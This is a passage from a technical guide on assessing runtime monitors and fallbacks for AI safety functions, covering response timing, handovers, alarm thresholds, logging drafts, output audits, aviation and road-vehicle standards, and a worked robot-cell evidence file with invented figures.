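| Fallback: the brakes stop the arm at 5 m/s² | 0.40 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.80 s | 0.60 s |
| Time from error to harm | 0.65 s | 0.90 s |

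At full speed, the response takes 0.15 seconds too long. The condition is slightly conservative because braking also slows the approach, but here the arm would still hit the worker at about 0.4 m/s. Halving the speed halves the braking time and lengthens the time before the arm and the worker meet. Acting on the first suspicious image would also meet the condition, since the full-speed response would take 0.60 seconds in total, but it would cause more false alarms.

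The assessor should check when the provider started timing. The full-speed stop takes 0.80 seconds in total, which exceeds the limit of 0.65 seconds. Timing it from the alarm gives only 0.45 seconds because that omits the 0.35 seconds before the alarm.

For moving equipment, TR 5469 adds that the system must still be able to reach a safe state when it decides to switch, despite the equipment's inertia. When the arm is at full speed, the alarm has to come within 0.20 seconds of the error to leave 0.45 seconds for the rest of the chain, but at half speed it can come up to 0.65 seconds after the error. Because the deadline depends on what the arm is doing, the provider should trigger test alarms at the worst point in its cycle, when it is moving towards the door at its fastest with its heaviest tray.

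Simulation is a weak substitute for these tests. TR 5469 gives the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops as an example of something difficult to emulate. It also describes an on-site test that repeats a safety stop several times to show statistically that the results stay within a limit. By the earlier formula for miss rates, if none of 59 stops is late, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of stops are late. Stops tested only on a cool morning with new brakes are poor evidence about stops at the end of a hot shift.

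### Stop, simpler controller or person

Evidence that a fallback works has to come from the conditions that set off the alarm. Suppose the robot's backup is a slower controller that uses a laser scanner to avoid people. The scanner misses 0.1% of people in dry air but 30% in steam, because the droplets scatter its beam. If 5% of entries into the cell happen in steam, the scanner misses 1.6% of people overall. But if 90% of alarms occur in steam, it misses 27% of the people in the cell when the backup takes over. A provider could truthfully report the 1.6%, so an assessor should ask for the failure rate during alarms.

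A stop is the simplest fallback and usually the easiest to test, since a relay and a brake don't rely on perception. But stopping is not always safe. If a robot arm has pinned a worker against a table, locking the brakes keeps the worker pinned. Cutting power can make a magnetic gripper drop its load. A ventilator that stops is more dangerous than one that continues at a fixed rate, and a delivery robot should not stop on a railway crossing. The provider should list the positions and tasks in which an alarm can occur and show that a stop is safe in each.

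The arm also has to stay stopped after an alarm. As the steam thins, the alarm may clear while the worker is still hard to see, and the network may again output "empty". An assessor could reasonably ask whether the arm can then restart by itself, and request a test in which the steam clears slowly around a mannequin. Requiring someone to check the cell and press a reset button is safer, but each false alarm then stops work for longer.

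A simpler controller suits equipment that has to keep working after an alarm. A ventilator, for example, might switch from learned control to a fixed breathing rate. The provider needs to show that the simpler controller can take over from any state the AI might leave the equipment in and that its sensors work in the conditions that triggered the alarm. The provider also needs to show how long the controller can run safely. A test that starts with the patient breathing normally would not show whether the fixed rate is safe for a patient the AI has just ventilated badly.

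Handing control to a person suits slower decisions, such as a doctor's review of a rejected scan. TR 5469 cautions that human oversight sometimes does not reduce risk enough and can add risk. It mentions a support system that simulates the outcomes of different decisions, but this helps only if the person has time to use it.

The draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has useful definitions for assessing a handover. In a handover, one controller releases the controls and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The new controller may not have done anything yet when the transfer is complete. For example, a delivery robot's software might release the controls in a hospital corridor immediately after an alarm. A remote operator confirms the takeover 6 seconds later and sends the first command 3 seconds after that. If the robot keeps rolling at 1 m/s,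 it travels 6 m with nobody in control and another 3 m before the operator acts. A better design would have a simpler controller stop the robot or hold it at a safe speed until the operator confirms.

To show that a handover works, the provider should raise unannounced alarms during ordinary shifts and measure the time to the first correct command. The slow responses matter more than the average. If the robot can wait safely for 10 seconds and 3 of 60 operators take longer, the handover fails for 5% of them, even if the average is 5 seconds. The tests should also show operators what they would see in a real alarm, because an operator who sees only the same steamy image as the network may be no better at finding the worker.

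Someone must also be on duty and alert enough to respond, which depends on staffing and fatigue. If nobody responds, the system needs a fallback, such as the automatic shutdown in AESIA's guide. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may eventually add requirements for handovers. DIN published it in August 2026 for comment until 7 October.

### False alarms and changes to the threshold

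False alarms reduce working time. If a robot arm stops unnecessarily four times an hour and each restart takes three minutes, its work cell loses 12 minutes an hour, or 20% of its availability. False alarms can also create risk, because a worker may have to enter the cell to check it before each restart.

The operators therefore have a good reason to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose they raise it from 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms fall from 32 to 4 per shift, but the arm now fails to stop for 11% of workers in steam, up from 4%. If one worker a day walks into the steam, the average time between missed stops falls from 25 days to 9. The operators notice the drop in false alarms immediately but may not discover the extra misses until the arm hits someone.

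An assessor can ask who can change the threshold, whether the system records the old and new values, and who retests the monitor afterwards. The enquiry draft of the quality-management standard calls for validation of small modifications. A password on the settings page is a sensible precaution, but the provider does not control the threshold if everyone on the shift knows the password.

A larger change may be a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, and the system then needs a new conformity assessment. The draft logging standard prEN 18229-1 adapts the Act's definition to mean a change made after the system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or modify its intended purpose. The table applies this definition to a monitor with a threshold of 0.80, where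 the provider's initial assessment covered thresholds from 0.75 to 0.85.

| New threshold | Planned in the initial assessment? | Effect on compliance | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82, set by the factory | Yes | None expected | No |
| 0.70, set by the provider | No | Probably none; fewer misses and more stops | Probably not |
| 0.90, set by the factory | No | The miss rate exceeds the limit in the risk file | Probably yes |

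Planning a range in advance helps the provider and is easy to test. Misses are most common at the top of the range and false alarms at the bottom, so tests at 0.75 and 0.85 cover every setting in between.

The draft's definition is slightly wider than the Act's because it refers to "applicable regulatory requirements", while the Act refers only to its own requirements for high-risk systems. A change that breached only machinery law might therefore meet the draft's definition but not the Act's, and the Act takes precedence.

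By raising the threshold, the factory may take on the provider's obligations without realising it. Under Article 25(1), a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system may become subject to those obligations, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The factory would then be responsible for evidence that it probably doesn't have. The instructions for use should therefore state the permitted range for the threshold and warn against going outside it.

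### Retesting in use

Conditions can change even if nobody touches the settings. For example, a new nozzle on the hot-water hose might produce a finer mist than the test images show. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), would require providers to regularly collect a dataset that represents actual use and retest the network on it. The frequency would depend on the risk assessment, with more frequent tests for high-risk applications.

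The retest must use the same acceptance limits as the original validation, such as a maximum miss rate of 1%. A provider who measures 3% in a retest and relaxes the limit to 4% has not passed.

A representative dataset takes time to collect. With one entry in steam a day, a factory collects about 90 in three months. If the arm stops in time on all 90, the failure rate is at most 3.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at most 1% would take 299 entries without a failure, or about ten months. The provider can test more often by staging entries or combining data from several factories, but it then has to show that these entries resemble those in the factory concerned.

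For networks that keep learning during use, the draft requires tests on the new and previous data. For example, testing on old images of workers hidden by steam would show whether a monitor had gradually learned to treat steam as normal. If a later stage of the life cycle includes a full re-evaluation, the provider must repeat the original validation and document how the network and its domain have changed.

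TR 5469 is less demanding. It describes incident statistics as ongoing evidence of safety performance, and recording field data as viable where conditions allow. It also suggests that developers consider intervening when the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. For the robot cell, one such assumption might be that steam accounts for no more than 5% of entries, which the factory can check with a humidity sensor and a door switch.

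### What the logging drafts require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists three purposes for these records: detecting risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and helping deployers oversee the system. Two standards in preparation cover the details. ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that by June ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry. Serbia's standards body lists the enquiry as closing on 27 July.

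Under prEN 18229-1, an event can be an expected change that does not occur. If a monitor raises an alarm and the relay stays closed, the system should therefore log both the alarm and the failure to stop, because otherwise the log would contain only the alarm.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs long enough to identify the harm and attribute it. A crushed hand is obvious the same day, but a tumour that an X-ray system missed might not be found for years.

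Logs must also support traceability, which in prEN 18229-1 means that an authority or provider can reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A monitor's log would reasonably include the model version and the alarm threshold in force. Without the threshold, the log would not show that the operators had raised it to 0.90.

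The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 uses risk to decide which events to detect and log. The technical documentation must justify those choices and specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. The draft's headings name "Outlier input" and "Out-of-domain inputs" as triggers for logging, so it clearly provides for the kind of alarm a runtime monitor raises. According to VDE, the information to log includes fallback mechanisms, notifications to users, and steps for escalation and recovery.

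The ISO/IEC draft also requires timestamps to be accurate and precise enough for the type of event. If the log shows an alarm at 14:02:07.35, an open relay at 07.40 and a stationary arm at 07.80, an assessor can confirm that the response took 0.45 seconds. The assessor could not do this if the log rounded times to whole seconds or if the camera's and relay's clocks disagreed. The system also needs to keep the images from before the alarm so that the assessor can determine how long the error had lasted.

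Logging uses computing power and, according to the draft, can reduce a system's performance. Saving images at the moment of an alarm could delay the stop, so the provider should run the timing tests with logging switched on.

### Auditing the outputs that the monitor accepted

Even a complete alarm log doesn't show which errors the monitor missed, because a miss produces no alarm. If investigators find that 12 of 400 logged alarms were genuine, then 3% of the alarms were justified, but the log would be the same whether the monitor had missed no errors or 50. A fall in the number of alarms could likewise mean either that conditions have improved or that the monitor has stopped detecting errors.

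The provider therefore has to sample the outputs the system accepted and check whether they are correct. The published drafts on monitors do not prescribe such an audit, but an assessor could reasonably ask for one. For example, a hospital system might accept 50,000 X-rays a year and refer the rest to a radiologist. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of the accepted results and find 2 errors, the estimated error rate is 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.02% to 0.72%, or about 12 to 360 errors a year.

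Even with this low error rate, the system can miss a large share of the sick patients. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had the disease and both errors were missed cases, the system missed 10% of the sick patients in the sample, with an interval from about 1% to 32%. The robot cell has the same problem, because most images show an empty cell. Auditors should use the door switch to find moments when someone was inside and check whether the arm stopped. They also need a source other than the camera, such as a thermal sensor.

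Reviewers often prefer to check the outputs with the lowest confidence, where errors are more common. This is efficient only if they also sample high-confidence outputs, as the invented example shows.

| Accepted X-rays | Number in a year | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the rejection threshold | 2,500 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 50 |
| Confident | 47,500 | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 95 |
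| All | 50,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 145 (0.29%) |

The overall 0.29% weights each group by its size, as in tests by condition. An audit of only the doubtful results would have missed the confident ones, which probably contain about two-thirds of the errors. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single error, so the next audit should include a larger number of confident results.

Small audits are also slow to reveal a decline. If the error rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, reviewers would expect four errors in a random 1,000 instead of two. But they would find four or more about one time in seven even if nothing had changed. A tenfold increase would be obvious. The provider should base the audit's size on how large a decline it needs to detect and how quickly.

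It should also decide in advance what result requires action. If the limit is 1%, three errors in 1,000 would pass because the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.87%, but four would fail because the upper end is 1.02%. TR 5469 recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios, and an audit can supply new scenarios before anyone is hurt. For instance, if a recording shows that the arm kept moving beside a worker in grey, the next test needs more people who blend into the background.

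## What aviation and road-vehicle safety documents ask of monitors

Auditing accepted outputs requires recordings of them. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, already wants recording to start no later than the AI system does and to continue as long as it operates, so the data cover periods without alarms as well as the alarms. It also wants developers to define the limits within which an AI component works and to monitor those limits in operation. Standards for road vehicles deal with similar problems, though much less of their text is public. None of this binds a company that sells factory robots or recruitment software, but an assessor can cite it to show that another sector considers a request reasonable.

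### EASA's objectives for monitors

In March 2024 EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). It consists largely of numbered objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval, and several of these objectives directly concern monitors.

| Objective | Operative words | Subject |
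|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | "detection of OoD input data" | An item that the requirements for the AI component should include |
| DA-03 | "define the set of parameters" | The component's operational design domain (ODD) |
| EXP-05 | "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" | Inputs |
| EXP-06 | "monitor that its outputs are within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries" | Outputs |
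| EXP-07 | "within the specified operational level of confidence" | Confidence in the outputs |
| EXP-18 | "procedures for handling possible outputs of the ODD monitoring" | Training and instructions for users |

EXP-05 calls for an input monitor in every system it applies to, whereas the AI Act lets the provider choose the measure. The concept paper scales its objectives by risk, so an applicant first has to check which ones apply.

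EXP-05 covers both the range of the input parameters and their distribution. Suppose a neural network uses camera images to help an aircraft find the runway, and its domain includes distances of 1 to 5 km and heights of 50 to 270 m. On a normal 3° descent, the aircraft is about 52 m up at 1 km and 262 m up at 5 km. An aircraft that is 250 m up at 1 km is inside both ranges, but its camera views the runway at 14°, which the training images may never show. A monitor that checks only the two ranges raises no alarm. EASA notes that the permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, so the developer could add a limit on the angle.

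EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the AI component, which is usually the same size or smaller. Suppose a landing system has to work in light fog, but its network performs well enough only in clear air. In light fog, the aircraft is outside the ODD but still inside the operational domain, and EASA expects other functions to maintain the intended behaviour, for example by using a radio landing aid. In dense fog, the aircraft is outside both, so the intended function is no longer possible, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the flight safe, such as an instruction to abandon the approach. A general assessor could also use this distinction, because a file that lists a single response to "unfamiliar inputs" may be combining two situations that need different responses.

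Experts in the AI component and in the system around it should review the ODD's parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. The concept paper gives developers little help with listing those parameters. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center wrote *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) because they found no further guidance on how to define these domains. For images, EASA suggests that an OOD detector "could be envisaged". This caution is probably right, given how such detectors have performed in benchmarks.

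### How much EASA expects a monitor to achieve

EASA wants performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often the AI component will fail. One approach in the concept paper starts with the error on the development data, $E_{\text{in}}$, and adds an upper bound $G$ on how much worse the network may do on new data:

$$E_{\text{out}}\le E_{\text{in}}+G$$

An error of 0.8% on the development data plus a bound of 0.4% gives an estimate of 1.2%. EASA warns that such errors are averages, which can hide poor performance in a particular condition, such as landing at night. The approach therefore includes searching for the parts of the ODD where errors are more common and mitigating them, for example by changing the architecture or limiting use. It also includes analyzing how later processing changes the failure probabilities. The monitoring objectives set no maximum miss rate.

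In the concept paper, a monitor's second role is to provide extra protection when the applicant cannot fully explain the network or fully show that it learned what it should. EASA's example is a monitor on the output that disables the AI system and hands over to a traditional backup. The safety assessment has to cover this arrangement and may require the backup to be independent of the AI component. EASA does not accept this arrangement as compensation for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. A provider who answered every question about hazards by pointing to the monitor would not succeed with that argument in aviation, and a general assessor could reasonably reject it too.

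For now, EASA will also accept only applications whose AI components contain no items at the highest assurance levels, which are A and B for aircraft equipment. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites a literature review that supports this caution. The review found that runtime monitoring, formal verification and architectural constraints each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

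### Do the aviation texts bind?

The concept paper is not binding by itself. Its foreword says it is not "definitive or detailed guidance", and its objectives use "should". But EASA may refer to the material in a certification project, for instance through a certification review item, which records an issue the applicant has to resolve. An aircraft manufacturer therefore has a practical reason to follow the paper that a robot manufacturer lacks.

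EASA is preparing formal rules on AI. It issued its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which would extend it to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

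The conference paper also lists questions for authorities to put to applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how anyone would detect drift in the data after deployment. Most of the questions would suit any sector. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic during abnormal operations.

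### Road vehicles

Three road-vehicle standards cover different causes of failure. If a car's camera fails to detect a pedestrian because of a loose connector, ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, applies. If every part worked but low sun dazzled the camera, ISO 21448 applies, because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It calls such circumstances "triggering conditions". If the neural network did badly in low sun because few of its training images were taken in those conditions, ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI, also applies.

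Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, describe how ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 fit together. The paper comes from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the chipmaker Infineon. ISO 26262 assigns automotive safety integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO 21448 instead uses acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer must decide how much risk may remain in the scenarios it has identified. Both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 emphasise monitoring after release, and a change to the model requires a review of the safety assumptions. Scholz and colleagues list out-of-distribution (OOD) detection among the verification topics that ISO/PAS 8800 adds.

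ISO sells the full text of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), but the contents list is public. Its headings cover deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", designing metrics and thresholds, technical safety measures during operation, collecting field data, and "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". The document also has a clause on requirements for conformity, so a manufacturer can claim to conform to it, which is not possible with TR 5469. The headings don't show whether a runtime monitor is mandatory, so an assessor who wants to rely on the standard for that point needs the wording of the clause.

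Scholz and colleagues apply the standards to an electric motor. A physical sensor usually tells the controller the rotor's position. To save cost and space, the developers replace the sensor at higher speeds with a neural network, which estimates the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle from four numbers derived from the motor's currents and voltages. The paper combines robustness tests during development with measures in operation, including OOD detection, so that the system can degrade gracefully when its inputs stop resembling the training data. The evaluation used a test motor that runs at 6,000 revolutions per minute, and Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that full automotive use would need retraining and new validation.

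This network is much easier to monitor than a camera network because its two outputs are the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle, and their squares must add up to one. If the rotor is at 30°, the correct outputs are 0.50 and 0.87. If the network outputs 0.50 and 0.40, the squares add up to 0.41, and a line of conventional code can raise an alarm. Outputs of 0.87 and 0.50 would pass this check, although they correspond to 60°. A second check can use the motor's speed. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, the rotor turns 3.6° in a tenth of a millisecond, so it cannot jump 30° in that time. Neither check would detect an error that grows slowly.

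The chip in this project meets level D of ISO 26262, but that rating does not cover the network running on it. Scholz and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 still governs the hardware and the surrounding software but does not address failures caused by inadequate data. They also found little guidance on combining the three standards, which can leave a manufacturer with duplicated documents and gaps between them. The problem is likely to be worse under general AI rules, where a provider may have to combine a machinery law, the AI Act and several unfinished standards.

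### Building a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documents, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) applies safety cases to learned components. It has six stages (scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment) and provides an argument pattern for each.

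For example, a car might have a stop-sign detector and a monitor that checks it. When the monitor flags a possible missed sign, the car slows down enough to stop at the junction. The main claim is that the car drives through at most one stop sign in 50,000 (an invented figure).

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 0.1% of signs | Drives past a random sample of signs in the area of use |
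| The monitor misses at most 1% of the detector's errors | Results on signs that the detector really missed |
| After a correct alarm, the car fails to slow in time in at most 1% of cases | Track tests with alarms at the worst moment |
| The car is in conditions that the tests covered | Checks of position, light and weather |

The reasoning that connects the first three claims to the main one is a short calculation. If $p_e$ is the detector's miss rate, $m$ the monitor's miss rate on the detector's errors and $r$ the failure rate of the response after a correct alarm, then the car drives through a sign with probability

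$$p=p_e\,[\,m+(1-m)\,r\,]$$

which here is $0.001\times(0.01+0.99\times0.01)$, or about 1 in 50,000. A provider who forgot the response would get 1 in 100,000. Half of the remaining risk comes from the response, so a better monitor could reduce the risk by half at most.

Writing the argument down also shows which evidence would take a very large amount of data to collect. By the earlier formula, supporting the claim about the monitor requires at least 299 of the detector's errors, and a detector that misses one sign in 1,000 would need to process about 299,000 signs to make that many. A provider who reports this claim after 5,000 signs probably used planted errors.

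The fourth claim, which involves OOD detection, is a condition on all the others. Hodge and colleagues reviewed OOD detection across the whole life of a system, from specification to operation. They define it broadly to include novelty, anomaly and outlier detection, and they cover systems in which machine learning can influence physical hazards. They found that earlier surveys had not focused on safety assurance, and that nobody had systematically examined how to plan, develop and apply OOD detection within safety engineering. They also see a problem with current practice because it needs most of the safety knowledge in advance, but the environment of an autonomous system may be partly unknown when engineers design the system.

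In their account, the safety case stays open after approval. The system has to keep checking its requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the case. An update strategy sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. If a country introduced a new design of stop sign, for example, the evidence for the detector's miss rate would no longer apply, even before any car failed to stop at one.

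### Four points compared

The table compares the sources on the points an assessor is most likely to raise. The road-vehicle entry draws on the public contents list and Scholz and colleagues.

| | EASA's concept paper | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Hodge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a monitor exist? | Expected for inputs, outputs and confidence, depending on risk | Monitoring after release, and technical measures in operation; public text does not settle whether these must include a runtime monitor | Yes, to check that design assumptions still hold |
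| Must someone measure its performance? | OOD detection is among the requirements to validate; no maximum miss rate | Metrics, thresholds and acceptance criteria; no public figures for monitors | Evidence for each safety requirement |
| Must it be independent? | Only where the safety assessment leads to that requirement | Public text does not settle this | Independent testers verify the model |
| Must someone test the response? | Users need procedures and training; verification where the safety assessment sets requirements | Safety validation of the AI system; public text names no specific test | A strategy must define the response to alerts |

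The sources most strongly support asking for a defined domain and some way to check it in use. They give weaker support to asking for independence, and the tester's independence is easily confused with the monitor's independence from the network. Using an independent tester does not stop the monitor and the network from failing together if they share a camera, training images and internal layers. Even EASA leaves the monitor's independence to the safety assessment, so an assessor working under general rules could hardly present full independence as established practice. The assessor could more easily defend asking the provider to list what the monitor and the network share.

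The aviation material goes further than the general AI drafts on how users should respond to a monitor's alarm. EASA wants users to be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them, and wants their training to cover what to do when an alarm is raised. To meet that standard, a file would need to describe the training as well as the alarm.

### Recruitment and credit

A robot arm can stop and an aircraft can abandon its approach, but a bank has no equivalent safe action when deciding on a loan application. Approving the loan may leave the applicant with debts they cannot repay, and refusing it may prevent them from buying a home. Waiting also does harm if the seller has another buyer. The closest fallback is to refer the application to a person, but that person must still make the decision, and human review has its own errors and delays.

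The demand for a defined domain transfers well to recruitment tools. A tool built to rank nurses is outside its domain when a hospital uses it to rank surgeons, and the hospital should stop using it that way. A nurse with a foreign qualification that appears only twice in the training data is inside the domain, but the data do not cover the case. Hodge and colleagues also describe a third kind of gap, in which the data were adequate but the model failed to learn from them. For instance, the model might misread career breaks despite thousands of examples. A familiarity check may find the first two kinds of gap, but only a check for errors is likely to find the third.

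Monitoring a credit model may even be easier than monitoring in a factory. EASA considers that checking the limits of a domain "could be a relatively simple task" for tabular data, which most credit models use. This is true of single values, but combinations are harder to check. A 22-year-old with 20 years at the same employer may be within the ranges for both age and length of employment, and a form with 20 fields has 190 pairs to consider.

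Alarms can also be unfair, a problem that doesn't arise in the robot cell, where a stop protects whoever is inside. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from people with short credit histories. Its monitor refers 30% of this group to a loan officer and 3% of everyone else. Overall coverage looks good at 94%, but people with short histories make up 10% of applicants and 53% of referrals. If a referral takes two weeks, the monitor slows the service mainly for recent immigrants and young people. An assessor should ask for coverage and waiting times by group, though there is little reason for the aviation and road-vehicle material on monitors to cover these measures.

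Human review needs the same scrutiny as any other fallback. EASA's conference paper suggests that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. By that standard, few recruitment tools would be exempt. If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, nobody has verified the other 380. The check on the 20 is also not independent if the recruiter sees their scores before reading their applications.

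Errors are also harder to measure in lending than in aviation. Investigators can establish where the runway was after a landing, but a bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid, so it can't tell which refusals were wrong. It could have a second officer review a random sample of refusals without seeing the model's score. If the officer would have approved 30 of 500, that 6% is a rate of disagreement rather than error, because some of those 30 loans might have gone bad. It is still better evidence than a miss rate that covers only approved borrowers.

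An assessor would be overreaching by requiring an OOD monitor for credit scoring just because EASA expects one for aircraft. EASA's concept paper is not definitive guidance even in aviation, and Hodge and colleagues limit their review to systems that can cause physical harm. The provider could reasonably choose a narrower product, or send every unusual application to an officer under a written rule. In either case, the assessor can ask how the bank recognises unusual applications, how long applicants wait, and how often the officer gets it wrong.

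## A worked evidence file for a person-detection monitor

This example and its figures are invented, but the laws and standards are real. A manufacturer plans to start selling a robot cell to food factories in March 2027. The cell has a camera, a neural network that detects people, an OOD monitor that compares each image with the training images, and a relay that stops the arm if the network detects someone or the monitor raises an alarm. The manufacturer buys the camera unit, including the network and the monitor, from a supplier that also sells it to other companies. Neither the network nor the monitor learns after the sale. The manual restricts the cell to dry air, normal lighting and a clean lens.

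### Which product rules apply

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers the robot cell and the camera unit. The camera unit is a "safety component" because the supplier sells it separately to fulfil a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the arm could pack trays without it.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to such a component. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements, including Article 15 on robustness, do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt.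 These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists a vision system that detects humans among the affected devices and says the manufacturer will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

An assessor therefore can't cite Article 15 against this manufacturer in March 2027. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the manufacturer may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards for a presumption of conformity. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only the quality-management standard as published, and that standard doesn't support any claim about the monitor's performance.

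*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain until 2028. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation will partly address this problem by requiring some machine-learning safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. However, the records serve only to demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request from an authority, so this rule gives the driver no right to see them.

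The camera unit may need third-party assessment. According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, this is compulsory for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase is undefined, and it is unclear whether it includes a network that stopped learning before the sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in the answer, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour still comes from learning. The regulation's rules on risk assessment suggest a narrower reading, since they refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. Intertek's reading better fits the purpose of the list of categories that require third-party assessment. One reason for listing a category is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and freezing a network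 doesn't remove that uncertainty.

| | Network sold as a separate component | Network built into the cell by its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen network counts as self-evolving | Notified body | Notified body, for that system only |
| A frozen network does not count | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Probably self-assessment |

The supplier of this camera unit probably needs a notified body on either reading. Even on the narrower reading, the unit is a protective device that detects people. The supplier could assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, and according to EUROGIP, no harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation address AI yet. The choice of reading would matter much more if the manufacturer had built the network into the cell.

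### How many people would the system miss?

People enter the cell 10,000 times a year, over 4,000 operating hours. In 2% of entries, the conditions are outside those in the manual, for example because steam has drifted over from the neighbouring line.

| | In domain | Out of domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries a year | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Share in which the network misses the person | 0.1% | 2% | |
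| Missed persons a year without the monitor | 9.8 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Share of those misses that the monitor fails to catch | 60% | 10% | |
| Missed persons a year with the monitor | 5.9 | 0.4 | 6.3 |

The monitor more than halves the number of missed persons, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of the network's errors in unfamiliar conditions. But 94% of the remaining misses happen in ordinary conditions, like the miss of the crouching worker in grey. An out-of-domain entry is more likely to end in an undetected miss than an ordinary one (0.2% against 0.06%), but ordinary entries are 49 times as common.

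Even a perfect OOD score would therefore prevent only 0.4 misses a year. Improving the monitor so that it caught 50% of the network's misses on ordinary images, instead of 40%, would prevent about one a year. Halving the network's in-domain miss rate would prevent almost three. This ranking doesn't depend on the exact share of unfamiliar conditions, because out-of-domain entries would have to make up 23% of all entries before they caused half of the remaining misses.

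The system misses 6.3 people in 4,000 operating hours, so it fails about 1.6 times per 1,000 hours. This is about 157 times the SIL 1 limit for a function in frequent use, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To meet the limit, the system could miss no more than one person in 25 years. Showing this by testing alone would take about 750,000 independent entries without a failure, or 75 years of use in this cell.

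Most missed persons may escape injury because the arm is often at the other end of the cell. This belongs in the risk assessment that determines which SIL the function needs, but it doesn't lower the function's failure rate. Engineers disagree about whether SIL figures suit learned components, but the gap here is too large for the answer to change the conclusion. Neither the monitor alone nor the network and monitor together can support the safety claim.

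The figure of 6.3 is also correct only if every alarm stops the arm in time. If 5% of the useful alarms came too late, the system would miss another 0.4 persons a year, which would cancel the benefit of a perfect OOD score.

### What a light curtain changes

Suppose the manufacturer fits a conventional light curtain across the entrance and connects it directly to the relay. The arm now stops when anyone breaks a beam, whether or not the network recognises a person. Steam dense enough to block a beam also stops the arm, so it interrupts production rather than leaving a worker undetected. The 6.3 misses still occur, but the curtain has already stopped the arm by then.

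The safety claim now depends on the curtain, the relay and the brakes. If their combined rate of dangerous failure is two in ten million hours, this cell would have one such failure in 1,250 years of operation. Engineers can support such a figure with ordinary reliability data. The curtain should reduce production only slightly, because the arm was already supposed to stop for every entry. If trays also pass through the entrance, the manufacturer can give them a separate opening too small for a person.

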